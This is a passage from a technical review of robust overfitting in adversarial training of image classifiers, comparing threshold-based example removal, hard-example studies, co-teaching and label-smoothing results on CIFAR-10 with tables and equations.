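The paper on robust weight perturbation contains a similar sweep. The method perturbs the weights only to raise losses that are at or below a threshold, c_min. Robust accuracy again rose and then fell, with its peak at 1.7. Yu and colleagues compared the method, using that threshold, with its two limiting cases on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy under PGD-20:

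| Training | Threshold | Best (%) | Last (%) | Best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 52.32 | 45.08 | 7.24 |
| Robust weight perturbation | 1.7 | 58.55 | 58.01 | 0.54 |
| AWP | infinite | 55.54 | 54.64 | 0.90 |

AWP applies weight perturbation to every example and still removes nearly all of the overfitting. Adding a threshold mostly improves robustness, by about three points at the best checkpoint, because it excludes the large-loss examples, where the perturbation doesn't help. So the fact that one threshold works best is not in itself evidence that the harmful examples lie below it.

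The two sweeps have similar peaks, at about 1.5 and 1.7. But overlapping teams ran them using closely related methods, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Whether small differences in the threshold matter

In the 2024 version of the follow-up, Yu and colleagues ran a finer sweep on CIFAR-10, varying t from 1.2 to 2.0, which lowers the matching probability of the true class from 0.30 to 0.14. In this sweep, they used a stronger attack on the small-loss examples and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy rose and then fell, but stayed between about 48.0% and 49.6%. No threshold in this range did noticeably worse than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 48.09% at its best checkpoint in the 2023 version.

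Differences of this size are meaningful only if repeated runs agree closely, and they do at the best checkpoint. In the 2023 version, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy over three runs was below 0.2 points. Hameed and Buesser found 0.15 over five runs of ordinary adversarial training. The rise and fall across the sweep could therefore be real if it spans a point or more.

Neighbouring thresholds are harder to tell apart. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a lead of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. Runs vary more at the last checkpoint, where Hameed and Buesser's standard deviation was 0.62 points, so a sweep of final accuracies would need more repetitions to show the same pattern.

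The accuracy reported for robust weight perturbation is also slightly inflated, because the threshold of 1.7 was chosen from a sweep for giving the highest test accuracy. Accuracy varies too little between runs for this to explain the three-point lead over AWP, but it could explain why 1.7 scored higher than 1.5.

Yu and colleagues also changed the threshold for factor ablation, one of their main experiments, from 1.5 in the 2023 version to 1.7 in the 2024 version. In this experiment, they removed either the perturbation alone or both the image and the perturbation from small-loss examples. At both thresholds, overfitting was still severe when they removed only the perturbation, but much milder when they removed the image too.

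The conclusion therefore does not depend on the exact threshold. This is a mild test, however, because moving from 1.5 to 1.7 adds only the images whose true class has a probability between 0.18 and 0.22. Repeating the experiment at 0.5 and 2.0 would show much more about how the threshold affects the result.

### Why a higher threshold reduces overfitting

Raising the threshold treats more examples and makes the network fit its training set less closely, and the treated examples may also include more of those that cause overfitting. Sweeping the threshold changes all three at once, but only the last would support the claim that small-loss examples are the cause.

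Increasing the amount of treatment can make robust accuracy rise and then fall, even when no threshold is used. Yu and colleagues showed this with AWP, which treats every example, by varying the size of the weight perturbation from zero to eight times a reference value. The best robust accuracy improved with small perturbations and dropped considerably with large ones. Any treatment that prevents overfitting but also somewhat reduces robustness could be expected to give a curve of this shape, whichever examples receive it.

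In the version of MLCAT that multiplies losses, the threshold also sets how much each small loss is multiplied. The trainer multiplies a loss of 0.05 by 30 to reach a threshold of 1.5, and by 60 to reach a threshold of 3.0. The sweep from 0 to 3.0 therefore increases both the number of examples treated and the multiplier applied to each.

For removal, the number of examples probably matters less, given what Dong, Liu and Shang found when they discarded images at random.

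A simpler explanation for the narrowing gap is that the network fits the training set less closely. A higher threshold raises the minimum training loss, which reduces how much training and test performance can differ. If the threshold is too high, the network also fails to learn things that would have helped on new images, and its robust accuracy drops. This explanation predicts both curves in the 2022 sweep and doesn't require a special group of harmful examples.

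If the harm instead comes from a definite group of examples with losses below some value, the gap should shrink until the threshold reaches that value and then level off, because the examples added later are harmless. The 2022 results can't show whether this happens, because the gap for the loss-multiplying version was already down to 0.03 points at a threshold of 1.5, too small to tell whether it would have levelled off.

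Applying one treatment to different loss ranges gives better evidence that the choice of examples matters, and not only their number. Yu and colleagues perturbed the weights to raise either the small losses or the large ones. Raising the small losses was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while raising the large ones did not stop it and made the network less robust.

A looser fit could still be the reason, because neither raising the large losses nor removing them stops the network from fitting the other images closely.

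A cleaner experiment would fix the number of treated examples and vary only the range of losses they come from. It could treat a fifth of every batch, choosing the images with losses nearest to 0.5 in one run, 1.5 in another and 2.0 in a third. If treating one range prevented much more overfitting than treating the others, at the same average training loss, this would be good evidence that the harmful examples have losses in that range.

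### Fixed thresholds and relative ones

The threshold can be a fixed share of each batch instead of a fixed loss, such as the 40% of images with the lowest losses. In a batch with losses of 0.05, 0.51, 1.39, 1.61 and 3.00, this selects the first two. A fixed share needs no adjustment for the number of classes, and it always selects the same number of images.

But selecting a fixed share of the images ignores how well the network has fitted them. A share of two in five would select that many even at the start of training, when a threshold of 1.5 selects hardly any. A fixed threshold is therefore better for testing whether close fitting late in training causes the overfitting, although it is harder to apply to a new dataset.

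Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches in the 2023 version of their follow-up. They kept the threshold of 1.5 and limited the share of each batch that could lie below it. When too many images did, the trainer altered some of them with AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image, until the share was low enough. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Largest share allowed below 1.5 | Best, PGD-20 (%) | Best, AutoAttack (%) | Last, AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack gap (points) |
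|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 52.17 | 47.77 | 41.61 | 6.16 |
| 0.8 | 52.26 | 48.08 | 43.78 | 4.30 |
| 0.6 | 53.95 | 48.48 | 44.44 | 4.04 |
| 0.4 | 55.46 | 46.98 | 44.18 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 55.99 | 45.18 | 43.29 | 1.89 |

Tightening the limit had much the same effect as raising the threshold. The gap kept narrowing as the limit fell to a share of 0.2, while the best AutoAttack accuracy peaked at a share of 0.6. PGD-20 accuracy also kept rising down to 0.2, so someone using only that attack would have chosen 0.2 and ended up with a less robust network. The 2022 sweep of ℓ_min appears to have relied on PGD-20, so its peak near 1.5 might lie elsewhere under AutoAttack.

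Even when images are ranked, the number to remove still needs tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. They removed up to 35% of the images, starting with either the hardest or the easiest. Removing the hardest first improved robust accuracy until about 20% were gone, and then accuracy began to decline.

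The turning point shifted with the perturbation budget, and Lee and colleagues expect it to depend on the dataset as well. They call the search for the best cut-off "an intractable proposition". Robust accuracy was 51.80% with the full training set, 53.36% without the 10,000 hardest images and 49.71% without the 10,000 easiest. "Easy" here means a good record over the whole of training rather than a small loss at one moment, so the drop without the easiest images does not directly contradict the data ablation results.

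Lee and colleagues use label smoothing instead of a cut-off, setting the target probability of the true class below 1. In their basic setting with ten classes, the target is 0.91, so training pushes the loss on the true label towards about 0.09, which acts as a soft floor. Their method smooths more for harder images, giving them higher floors without dividing the training set into two groups.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) save computation by attacking only part of each batch, choosing the images by rank. One of their criteria is the margin, the network's raw score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer however many classes there are, so a cut-off at zero would mean the same thing on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, unlike a fixed loss cut-off of 1.5.

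Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that margin and loss both describe a single point. They prove that a network's loss on an image can be arbitrarily small while its outputs change arbitrarily fast nearby. This is mainly a problem for the loss on the unaltered image. The adversarial loss comes from searching the area around the image, so a small value means the attack found no damaging change within the budget.

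Asante and colleagues rank images by how much the model's outputs change under harmless edits, and they attack only the top 20% or 30% of each batch. On CIFAR-10, attacking 20% and 30% gave similar robust accuracies under a 50-step PGD attack, 38.49% and 37.85% respectively. They aimed to speed up training and report no best-last gaps, so their results don't show whether this kind of selection would reduce robust overfitting.

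A threshold can also differ from image to image. Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, developed such a method for non-adversarial training. They train auxiliary networks on part of the data and use their predictions on the held-out images to give each image its own floor:

$$\theta_i = -\ln\big[(1-\gamma)\, p_i + \gamma\big]$$

Here p_i is the probability that a network gives to the true class of image i without having trained on it. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, keeps the floor from becoming extremely high when that network is badly wrong. With γ = 0.5, a photograph of a typical frog with p_i = 0.95 has a floor of 0.03, while one of a frog from an odd angle with p_i = 0.10 has a floor of 0.60. When the loss on an image drops below its floor, training pushes it back up.

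This is closer to Feldman's definition of memorisation than a fixed threshold is, because each image's floor depends on how well a network does on that image without training on it.

Bae and colleagues consider a single threshold reasonable for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where most held-out losses are 0.5 or lower, but less suitable for CIFAR-100 or for data with wrong labels, where losses vary widely. The case for individual thresholds is stronger in adversarial training, where losses probably vary widely even on CIFAR-10 because the networks misclassify about half of all unseen images under attack.

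The drawback is the extra computation, because each auxiliary network would need adversarial training too. Bae and colleagues save time by training one network on all the data, then resetting its last few layers and retraining it with some images held out. The floors from this shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those from 50 networks trained with different images held out. The shortcut may be less reliable in adversarial training, because the early layers were trained on every image, and anything they memorised would make the held-out losses too low.

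## Are small-loss examples easy, or hard ones that have been memorised?

A photograph of a typical frog and one of a frog from an odd angle can both end up with a small loss, so a single threshold puts them in the same group. Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to some of the examples in this group. Other researchers attribute it to hard examples, the images whose adversarial loss stays high compared with that of other images. Both explanations may be about the same images at different times, because a hard example becomes a small-loss example once the network has fitted it. Most of the evidence fits that reading, though the main studies did not test it directly.

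### Fitting images with random labels

Dong and colleagues tested how much an adversarially trained network can memorise by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. One frog might carry the label "truck" and the next "ship", so nothing the network learns from one image helps with another. They tried this with PGD training and with TRADES, which minimises a different quantity:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_w(x_i) \,\|\, f_w(x_i')\big) \Big]$$

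The first term is the natural loss, and it is the only term that uses the label. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's prediction on the perturbed image is from its prediction on the original. The weight β, which was 6 in these experiments, sets how much that difference counts.

With random labels, PGD training never converged, although it fits the true labels almost perfectly. TRADES still fitted 99.55% of the attacked training images, and its accuracy on attacked test images was 0.15%. By Feldman's definition, the TRADES network had memorised almost its whole training set, because a network that had not been trained on an image would match its random label only about 10% of the time. A small loss late in training therefore does not prove that an image was easy.

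PGD training didn't fail because the network was too small, since the same network fitted the random labels under TRADES. Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. If J is the adversarial loss and ℓ the natural loss on one image, they prove that for any two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla J(w_1) - \nabla J(w_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla \ell(w_1) - \nabla \ell(w_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

K limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. When the two weight settings are very close, the first term on the right is nearly zero but 2εK is not, so the bound allows a tiny weight update to change the adversarial gradient a lot. The gradients that Dong and colleagues measured did change abruptly. TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the unperturbed images first. When Dong and colleagues started PGD training on the natural loss and shifted gradually to the adversarial loss, it fitted the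 random labels too.

PGD training also worked when only some of the labels were random, although it failed when 80% were. In these runs, accuracy on test images peaked before the network fitted the wrongly labelled training images. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels. Robust overfitting with the true labels looks much the same, in that test accuracy peaks and the network then fits the training set more and more closely.

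### Correct labels that act like noise

CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct, so Dong and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from one-hot labelling, which gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some images are close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can remove much of the evidence for the right one. A probability of 1 is then the wrong target, even though the label names the correct class.

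Suppose the best possible prediction for an attacked photograph of a distant bird is 60% bird and 40% aeroplane. A network that predicts this has a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training keeps pushing the loss lower, but the network can only get below 0.51 by memorising the photograph. For a typical frog, the best possible prediction might be 97% frog, so the loss can fall to about 0.03 without memorisation. On this view, a loss of 0.1 is a sign of memorisation for the bird but not for the frog.

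Dong, Liu and Shang (a different Dong), who ran the data-quality experiments, developed a similar idea in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). They attribute the noise to a mismatch between the true label distribution of an adversarial example and the label it receives in training. They also argue that robust overfitting is the early part of an "epoch-wise double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. They greatly reduce the overfitting by replacing the usual labels with corrected versions of the network's predicted probabilities.

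Labels that really are wrong can do similar damage. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues increased the share of wrong labels in simple image problems. Error under attack rose sharply, while error on unperturbed test images grew much more slowly. One way to picture this is that a model that fits a frog labelled "truck" also predicts "truck" in a small region around that image. Few test images fall in that region by chance, but an attacker can push nearby frog images into it.

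Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the one-hot-label hypothesis. Robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation budget is small, and the same images tend to be hard for separately trained networks. To test how similar the difficulty rankings are, they trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by each network's adversarial loss. Kendall's rank coefficient between the rankings was 0.85. This coefficient is the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders, so about 92.5% of pairs were in the same order. For two networks of different designs, the coefficient was 0.78, which means about 89% of pairs were in the same order.

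Neither result settles much about what causes robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues started from the same fact about small budgets and reached a different conclusion. The rank agreement does show that hardness depends largely on the images rather than on chance in one training run. But images could be consistently hard without causing robust overfitting, so testing whether they cause it required training networks with and without them.

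### Training on easy and hard images separately

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, scored each image by its adversarial loss averaged over all epochs:

$$d(x) = \Pr\big[\bar{\ell}(x) < \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\bar{\ell}(x) = \bar{\ell}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here ℓ̄(x) is the average loss on image x, and x̃ is an image drawn at random from the same set. The score is the share of images with a higher average loss than x, with ties counting half. Although it is called a difficulty score, it is higher for easier images, ranging from about 0 for the hardest to about 1 for the easiest.

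The scores barely depend on the network. When Liu and colleagues changed the architecture or halved the number of epochs, an image's score moved by less than 0.04 on average, compared with more than 0.3 for two unrelated rankings. Ranking images by how often the network misclassified them gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.95.

They then trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, split equally among the classes. The network showed no robust overfitting on the 10,000 easiest images. With 10,000 random images, robust accuracy fell late in training as usual. With the 10,000 hardest, the network overfitted most, and its robust test accuracy never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing. With other optimisers, the network fitted the hardest images better, but the test result did not improve. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern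 on SVHN with 20,000 images in each group.

All three CIFAR-10 sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Using only easy images still lowered robust accuracy in a similar experiment by Lee and colleagues, where a larger network reached 39.56% when trained on the 10,000 easiest images, about 12 points below its result with the full training set. When trained on the 10,000 hardest, it reached 8.68%.

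The attack makes the hardest images a poor basis for learning, since in ordinary training they work almost as well as the easiest. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the same two groups without attacks, and accuracy on unperturbed test images was 77.60% for the hardest group and 78.46% for the easiest.

Liu and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of why this might be. Each of two classes is a cloud of points, centred at rη for one class and −rη for the other, where η is a vector of length 1. A small r means that the clouds overlap and the examples are hard. If a linear classifier trains only on examples with distance r_l, its expected error under an attack of size ε is:

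$$R(r_l, \varepsilon) = \sum_{k} p_k \, \Phi\big(r_k \, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The share of test examples with distance r_k is p_k, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. g is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's learned direction and the correct direction, η. It increases with r_l, so harder training data, which have a smaller r_l, leave the learned direction further from η.

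For example, suppose every test example has r = 2, and g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.5 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 15.9%. With ε = 0.5, they are 9.7% and 30.9%, so the attack widens the difference from about 12 percentage points to 21. The theorem assumes far more dimensions than training examples, and classes that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. It describes a fully trained classifier, so it doesn't explain why robust accuracy would rise and then fall during training.

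Liu and colleagues divided the full training set into ten equal groups by difficulty. The loss fell fastest on the easiest group early in training and on the harder groups late in training, when robust test error rose.

That is a correlation, but Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, intervened at the right moment. They kept a running average of the network's confidence in the true class of each attacked image:

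$$c_i^{t} = \alpha \, c_i^{t-1} + (1 - \alpha)\, p_y(x_i')$$

The constant α sets how slowly the average changes from one epoch t to the next, and p_y is the current probability of the true class. They trained with TRADES up to the first learning-rate cut, then changed the weight on the natural loss for the 30% of images with the lowest confidence. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 improved accuracy on unperturbed test images but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced accuracy. The same changes had less effect when applied to the 30% of images with the highest confidence.

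Ge and colleagues also compared published methods that treat hard images differently. MART and GAIRAT put more emphasis on resisting attacks on hard images, and both worsen robust overfitting. FAT and TEAT put less emphasis on this, and both reduce robust overfitting. The methods differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the direct intervention.

Training less on hard images can also sharply reduce robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability that the network assigned to its true class under attack, and this improved a fast version of adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues applied the same weighting to ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 21.93%.

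Hard images seem useful for part of training. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones. The best checkpoint kept improving as the training set grew, but the last checkpoint did not always. A network can apparently learn something general from hard images before it starts to memorise them.

### The small-loss rule

Researchers who work with wrongly labelled data often keep the examples with small losses. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise exceptions, so for a while correctly labelled images have smaller losses than wrongly labelled ones. This method becomes less reliable later in training, because the network can eventually fit the wrong labels too.

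Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this rule with two networks. Each network selects the small-loss images in a batch for the other to train on. The exchange helps because a network that has started to memorise a wrong label gives that image a small loss, and would keep selecting it for its own training. The other network may not have memorised that label.

Dong and colleagues adapted Co-teaching to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and compared it with their own remedy, temporal ensembling. Temporal ensembling keeps all the images and penalises predictions that move away from a running average of the network's earlier ones, so predictions on hard images can stay uncertain. PGD-10 is a ten-step version of the usual test attack.

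| Training | Best, PGD-10 (%) | Last, PGD-10 (%) | Gap (points) | Best, AutoAttack (%) | Last, AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 0.75 | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 0.96 | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Co-teaching removed most of the overfitting and raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by almost two points. It did less well than temporal ensembling, and Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the images that co-teaching discards.

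This result is hard to reconcile with the view that small-loss examples are harmful in themselves. Co-teaching trains on exactly those examples and sets no lower limit on their losses, so the networks can keep fitting them more closely. If a small loss were enough to do harm, Co-teaching should have made robust overfitting worse.

### Two ways to discard large-loss images

Yu and colleagues also discarded large-loss examples, and robust accuracy still fell. The difference is probably because they chose what to discard using a fixed range of losses, whereas Co-teaching normally keeps a set share of each batch.

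A batch late in training might have losses of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 1.20. A rule that removes losses above 1.5 would keep all five images, while a rule that keeps the three lowest losses would drop the images at 0.60 and 1.20, even if those losses would have counted as small earlier in training. The fixed cutoff lets a hard image back into training once its loss falls below 1.5, but the ranking excludes it for as long as it is harder than the rest of its batch, and excluding it helps to keep it hard.

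An experiment by Lee and colleagues counts against another possibility, that epoch 100 was too late to start removing large-loss examples. They trained a network on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images plus 10,000 random ones until the learning-rate cut. They then continued training in three separate runs, using all 20,000 images, only the random ones or only the hardest ones. Robust test accuracy fell in both runs that kept the hardest images and rose in the run that dropped them.

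Removing hard images at the learning-rate cut can therefore prevent the fall, as long as they are chosen by their record over many epochs and are not put back. In their experiments with the full training set, Lee and colleagues likewise used every image until epoch 90, then removed the hardest. Their network had already learned from the hard images by then, so the improvement they got from removing them is compatible with the improvement Liu and colleagues got from including them.

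Co-teaching also uses a second network, unlike large-loss removal, and may leave fewer images in each update. Dong and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the ranking.

### Are the transformed examples the hard ones?

The same image can fall into different groups depending on whether it is sorted by its loss at one moment or by its average loss over training. The table gives invented losses for four training images, with a threshold of 1.5 and the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100.

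| Image | Loss at epoch 90 | Loss at epoch 180 | Average loss | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frog | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | original small-loss |
| Frog half hidden by leaves | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.30 | transformed small-loss |
| Frog from an odd angle | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.05 | transformed small-loss |
| Frog labelled "truck" | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.80 | large-loss |

At epoch 180, the threshold groups the first three images together. Average loss over the whole of training separates them and places the odd-angle frog much closer to the mislabelled image. If this is typical, Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues could both be right about the odd-angle frog, because its loss is small when it does the harm but its average loss is that of a hard example.

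The best support for this comes from another experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both networks on those images. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy, while the second reached about 0%. A network did well on the 5,000 easiest images even without training on them.

This is very close to Feldman's test for memorisation, although it leaves out 5,000 images at once. Removing similar images together could make each look more dependent on memorisation than if it alone were removed. Even so, a change from 0% to 100% is about as large as possible. A network that correctly classifies nearly all of its attacked training images is likely to have low losses on most of them too, so many of the hardest images would probably count as small-loss examples by the end of training.

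The timing fits too. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on hard training images under attack began to climb at the learning-rate cut, just as robust test accuracy started to fall. Accuracy on the easy ones hardly changed. Yu and colleagues' transformed examples, the main source of the overfitting, also cross the threshold after the learning-rate cut. The original small-loss examples, which do little harm, behave like Liu and colleagues' easiest images.

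But the transformed examples and the hard examples can't be exactly the same group. The half-hidden frog in the table is a transformed example but only moderately hard, because it started just above the threshold. Other hard images may never fall below the threshold, especially in a smaller network, which fits fewer of the unusual images under attack. Yu and colleagues' main experiments used an 18-layer network, much smaller than the one Lee and colleagues used.

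Data ablation also raises a problem for the hard-example account. If the trainer skips every image with a loss below 1.5, only the images that are hardest for the network at that moment remain. Yu and colleagues found that this eliminated overfitting, whereas Liu and colleagues' results might lead one to expect severe overfitting. One possible reason is that data ablation keeps returning typical images to training. Another is that it stops fitting an image once the loss falls below 1.5. In that case, the harm would come mainly from the last stage of fitting, when the network becomes more confident about an image than it should be.

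Lee and colleagues' label smoothing, which sets higher floors for harder images, comes closest to testing this idea. The target probability of the true class ranged from 1 for the easiest image to 0.5 for the hardest, which put a floor of about 0.69 under the loss on the hardest. For comparison, they smoothed every label equally, with almost the same average target of about 0.9. They tested the networks with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar to AutoAttack:

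| Treatment of CIFAR-10, PGD training | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.80 |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 51.99 |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 52.56 |
| More smoothing for harder images | 54.03 |

The two kinds of smoothing were applied in about the same total amount, so the two-point difference comes mostly from which images received it. The treatments ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that confident fitting does more harm on hard images than on easy ones. It is less direct evidence about the best-last gap, because the comparison is of robust accuracy, not how far it fell.

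The labels of the hardest images also seem to add very little to robustness. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy at the end of training was 45.67%, compared with 46.07% with the true labels. Leaving the images out gave 48.81%, still about three points below the 51.80% that ordinary training reached at its best, so the hardest tenth of the data is probably not the only cause of the overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang also had to remove much more than a tenth of the data to stop it.

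Lee and colleagues offer a theory of how memorising hard images could reduce robustness. In their model, m normal examples share a feature that survives attack. Another n hard examples have only features that an attack can reverse, plus a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in training but not on new images. Adversarial training gives the two useful features these weights:

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorisation}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2 + n^2}}$$

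With 40,000 normal examples and 10,000 hard ones, the weights are about 0.97 and 0.24. As n grows, the classifier relies more on the memorisation feature, and robust accuracy falls on new examples of both kinds. The fall on normal examples also depends on a constant offset in the classifier. If the offset is zero, adding hard examples doesn't affect normal ones. These results are largely built into the theory's assumptions, because it gives hard examples no robust feature. Lee and colleagues accept that real images don't divide so neatly into normal and hard.

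Some of the improvement from removing hard images may come from changing the mix of classes. CIFAR-10's hardest images are concentrated in certain classes, and Lee and colleagues normally removed the hardest images without regard to class. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% in this way raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing equal numbers from every class raised it only to 54.22%. Liu and colleagues balanced the classes in their subsets and still found a large difference between easy and hard images, so the mix of classes can't be the whole explanation.

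Cross-tabulating the two measures would be a direct check. Yu and colleagues recorded when losses crossed a threshold, and Liu, Lee and their colleagues ranked images by their record over training, but none of them reported a table combining the two. An experimenter could produce one from a single training run by logging the adversarial loss on every image at every epoch, dividing the images into ten groups by average loss, and counting the original, transformed and large-loss examples in each group.

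If most of the transformed examples were in the hardest groups, the two accounts would largely describe the same images. If most were in the middle groups, the experimenter could remove equal numbers of hard and middling transformed examples separately and see which removal did more to stop the fall in robust accuracy.

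## Does the harm come from the images or from the perturbations?

A perturbed training example consists of a photograph and the small changes the attack makes to it. Data ablation removes both, so it cannot show which one causes the harm. Yu and colleagues separated the two in their 2023 follow-up and concluded that robust overfitting comes from the photographs. But their runs with weaker and stronger attacks are more consistent with the harm depending on how closely the network fits small-loss examples, whether or not those examples are perturbed.

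### Factor ablation

When Yu and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with training that drops small-loss examples after epoch 100, they also included a third run. It kept the small-loss photographs but removed their perturbations. The three runs were identical up to epoch 100 and then differed as follows:

| After epoch 100 | Small-loss photographs | Their perturbations | Robust overfitting |
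|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | kept | kept | severe |
| Perturbations removed | kept | removed | severe |
| Whole examples removed | removed | removed | much milder |

Large-loss examples stayed in training, with their perturbations, in all three runs.

The last two runs differ only in whether the network is still trained on the small-loss images. Yu and colleagues therefore infer that "normal data", their term for unperturbed images, causes robust overfitting. Yu draws the same conclusion in the 2024 thesis. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100, with the larger Wide ResNet-34-10 and with TRADES.

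A fourth run, with the perturbations but not the photographs, would complete the experiment, but it is impossible because there would be nothing to perturb. The three runs show that training on small-loss photographs does harm with or without perturbations, but possibly for different reasons. For example, the network might memorise the perturbed photographs, and learn from the unperturbed ones to rely on details that an attack can easily change.

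### Weaker and stronger attacks on small-loss examples

Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on small-loss examples. For each batch, the trainer follows these steps:

1. Attack every image with the usual budget of 8/255 and compute the adversarial losses.
2. Select the images whose losses are below the threshold t.
3. Attack the selected images again with a different budget, ε_a.
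4. Update the weights, using the new perturbations for the selected images and the original ones for the rest.

The budget for image i is therefore:

$$\varepsilon_i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon_a & \text{if } \ell_i < t \\ 8/255 & \text{if } \ell_i \ge t \end{cases}$$

In the 2024 version, the number of PGD steps grows with the perturbation budget, from 10 at 8/255 to 20 at 16/255, so stronger attacks take more computation.

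The table gives the 2023 version's CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. The test attacks had a budget of 8/255, whatever the training budget.

| Budget on small-loss examples | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | PGD-20 gap (points) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | AutoAttack gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/255 | 50.75 | 41.30 | 9.45 | 45.17 | 36.61 | 8.56 |
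| 4/255 | 51.09 | 41.38 | 9.71 | 46.26 | 39.11 | 7.15 |
| 8/255 | 51.96 | 43.56 | 8.40 | 47.74 | 41.42 | 6.32 |
| 12/255 | 54.80 | 49.99 | 4.81 | 48.59 | 45.36 | 3.23 |
| 16/255 | 56.35 | 53.20 | 3.15 | 49.11 | 46.24 | 2.87 |
| 20/255 | 55.90 | 53.24 | 2.66 | 48.19 | 45.46 | 2.73 |
| 24/255 | 54.71 | 52.54 | 2.17 | 46.86 | 44.63 | 2.23 |

Yu and colleagues say the network shows almost no robust overfitting once the budget is large enough, such as 16/255. This slightly overstates the result, since about three points of overfitting remain at that budget. The improvement in the best checkpoint is also smaller than it looks under PGD-20. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 4.39 points under PGD-20 but only 1.37 under AutoAttack, and accuracy on unperturbed test images drops from 81.92% to 77.48%.

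With a budget of 0/255, small-loss examples are treated as in the factor ablation run without perturbations. The gap is wider at 0/255 than at 8/255, by about one point under PGD-20 and more than two under AutoAttack. The ordinary perturbations on small-loss examples therefore seem to reduce overfitting somewhat, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that these perturbations don't cause it.

But the same table suggests that the images alone are unlikely to explain the harm. Every row keeps them in training, yet the PGD-20 gap ranges from 9.71 points down to 2.17. The strength of the attack on the images therefore matters too, at least if a controlled comparison between two runs is enough to show that the images matter.

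The stronger attack does less to reduce the gap in robust accuracy between checkpoints when the network is larger. With Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 version reports a PGD-20 gap of 8.26 points for ordinary adversarial training and 9.39 points with the stronger attack. Under AutoAttack, the gap hardly changed, from 6.57 to 6.45 points. Robust accuracy was higher with the stronger attack at both checkpoints, but it fell by about as much between them. A larger network may have enough capacity to fit the harder examples too. The 2024 version reports that the gap on this network narrows as the budget rises, so the earlier result may partly reflect the settings used.

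### How unperturbed images change training

Removing the perturbation from an image makes it easier to fit, but also turns part of adversarial training into ordinary training, which produces almost no robustness. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 without any attack. The network correctly classified 94.23% of unperturbed test images and 0% under PGD-20.

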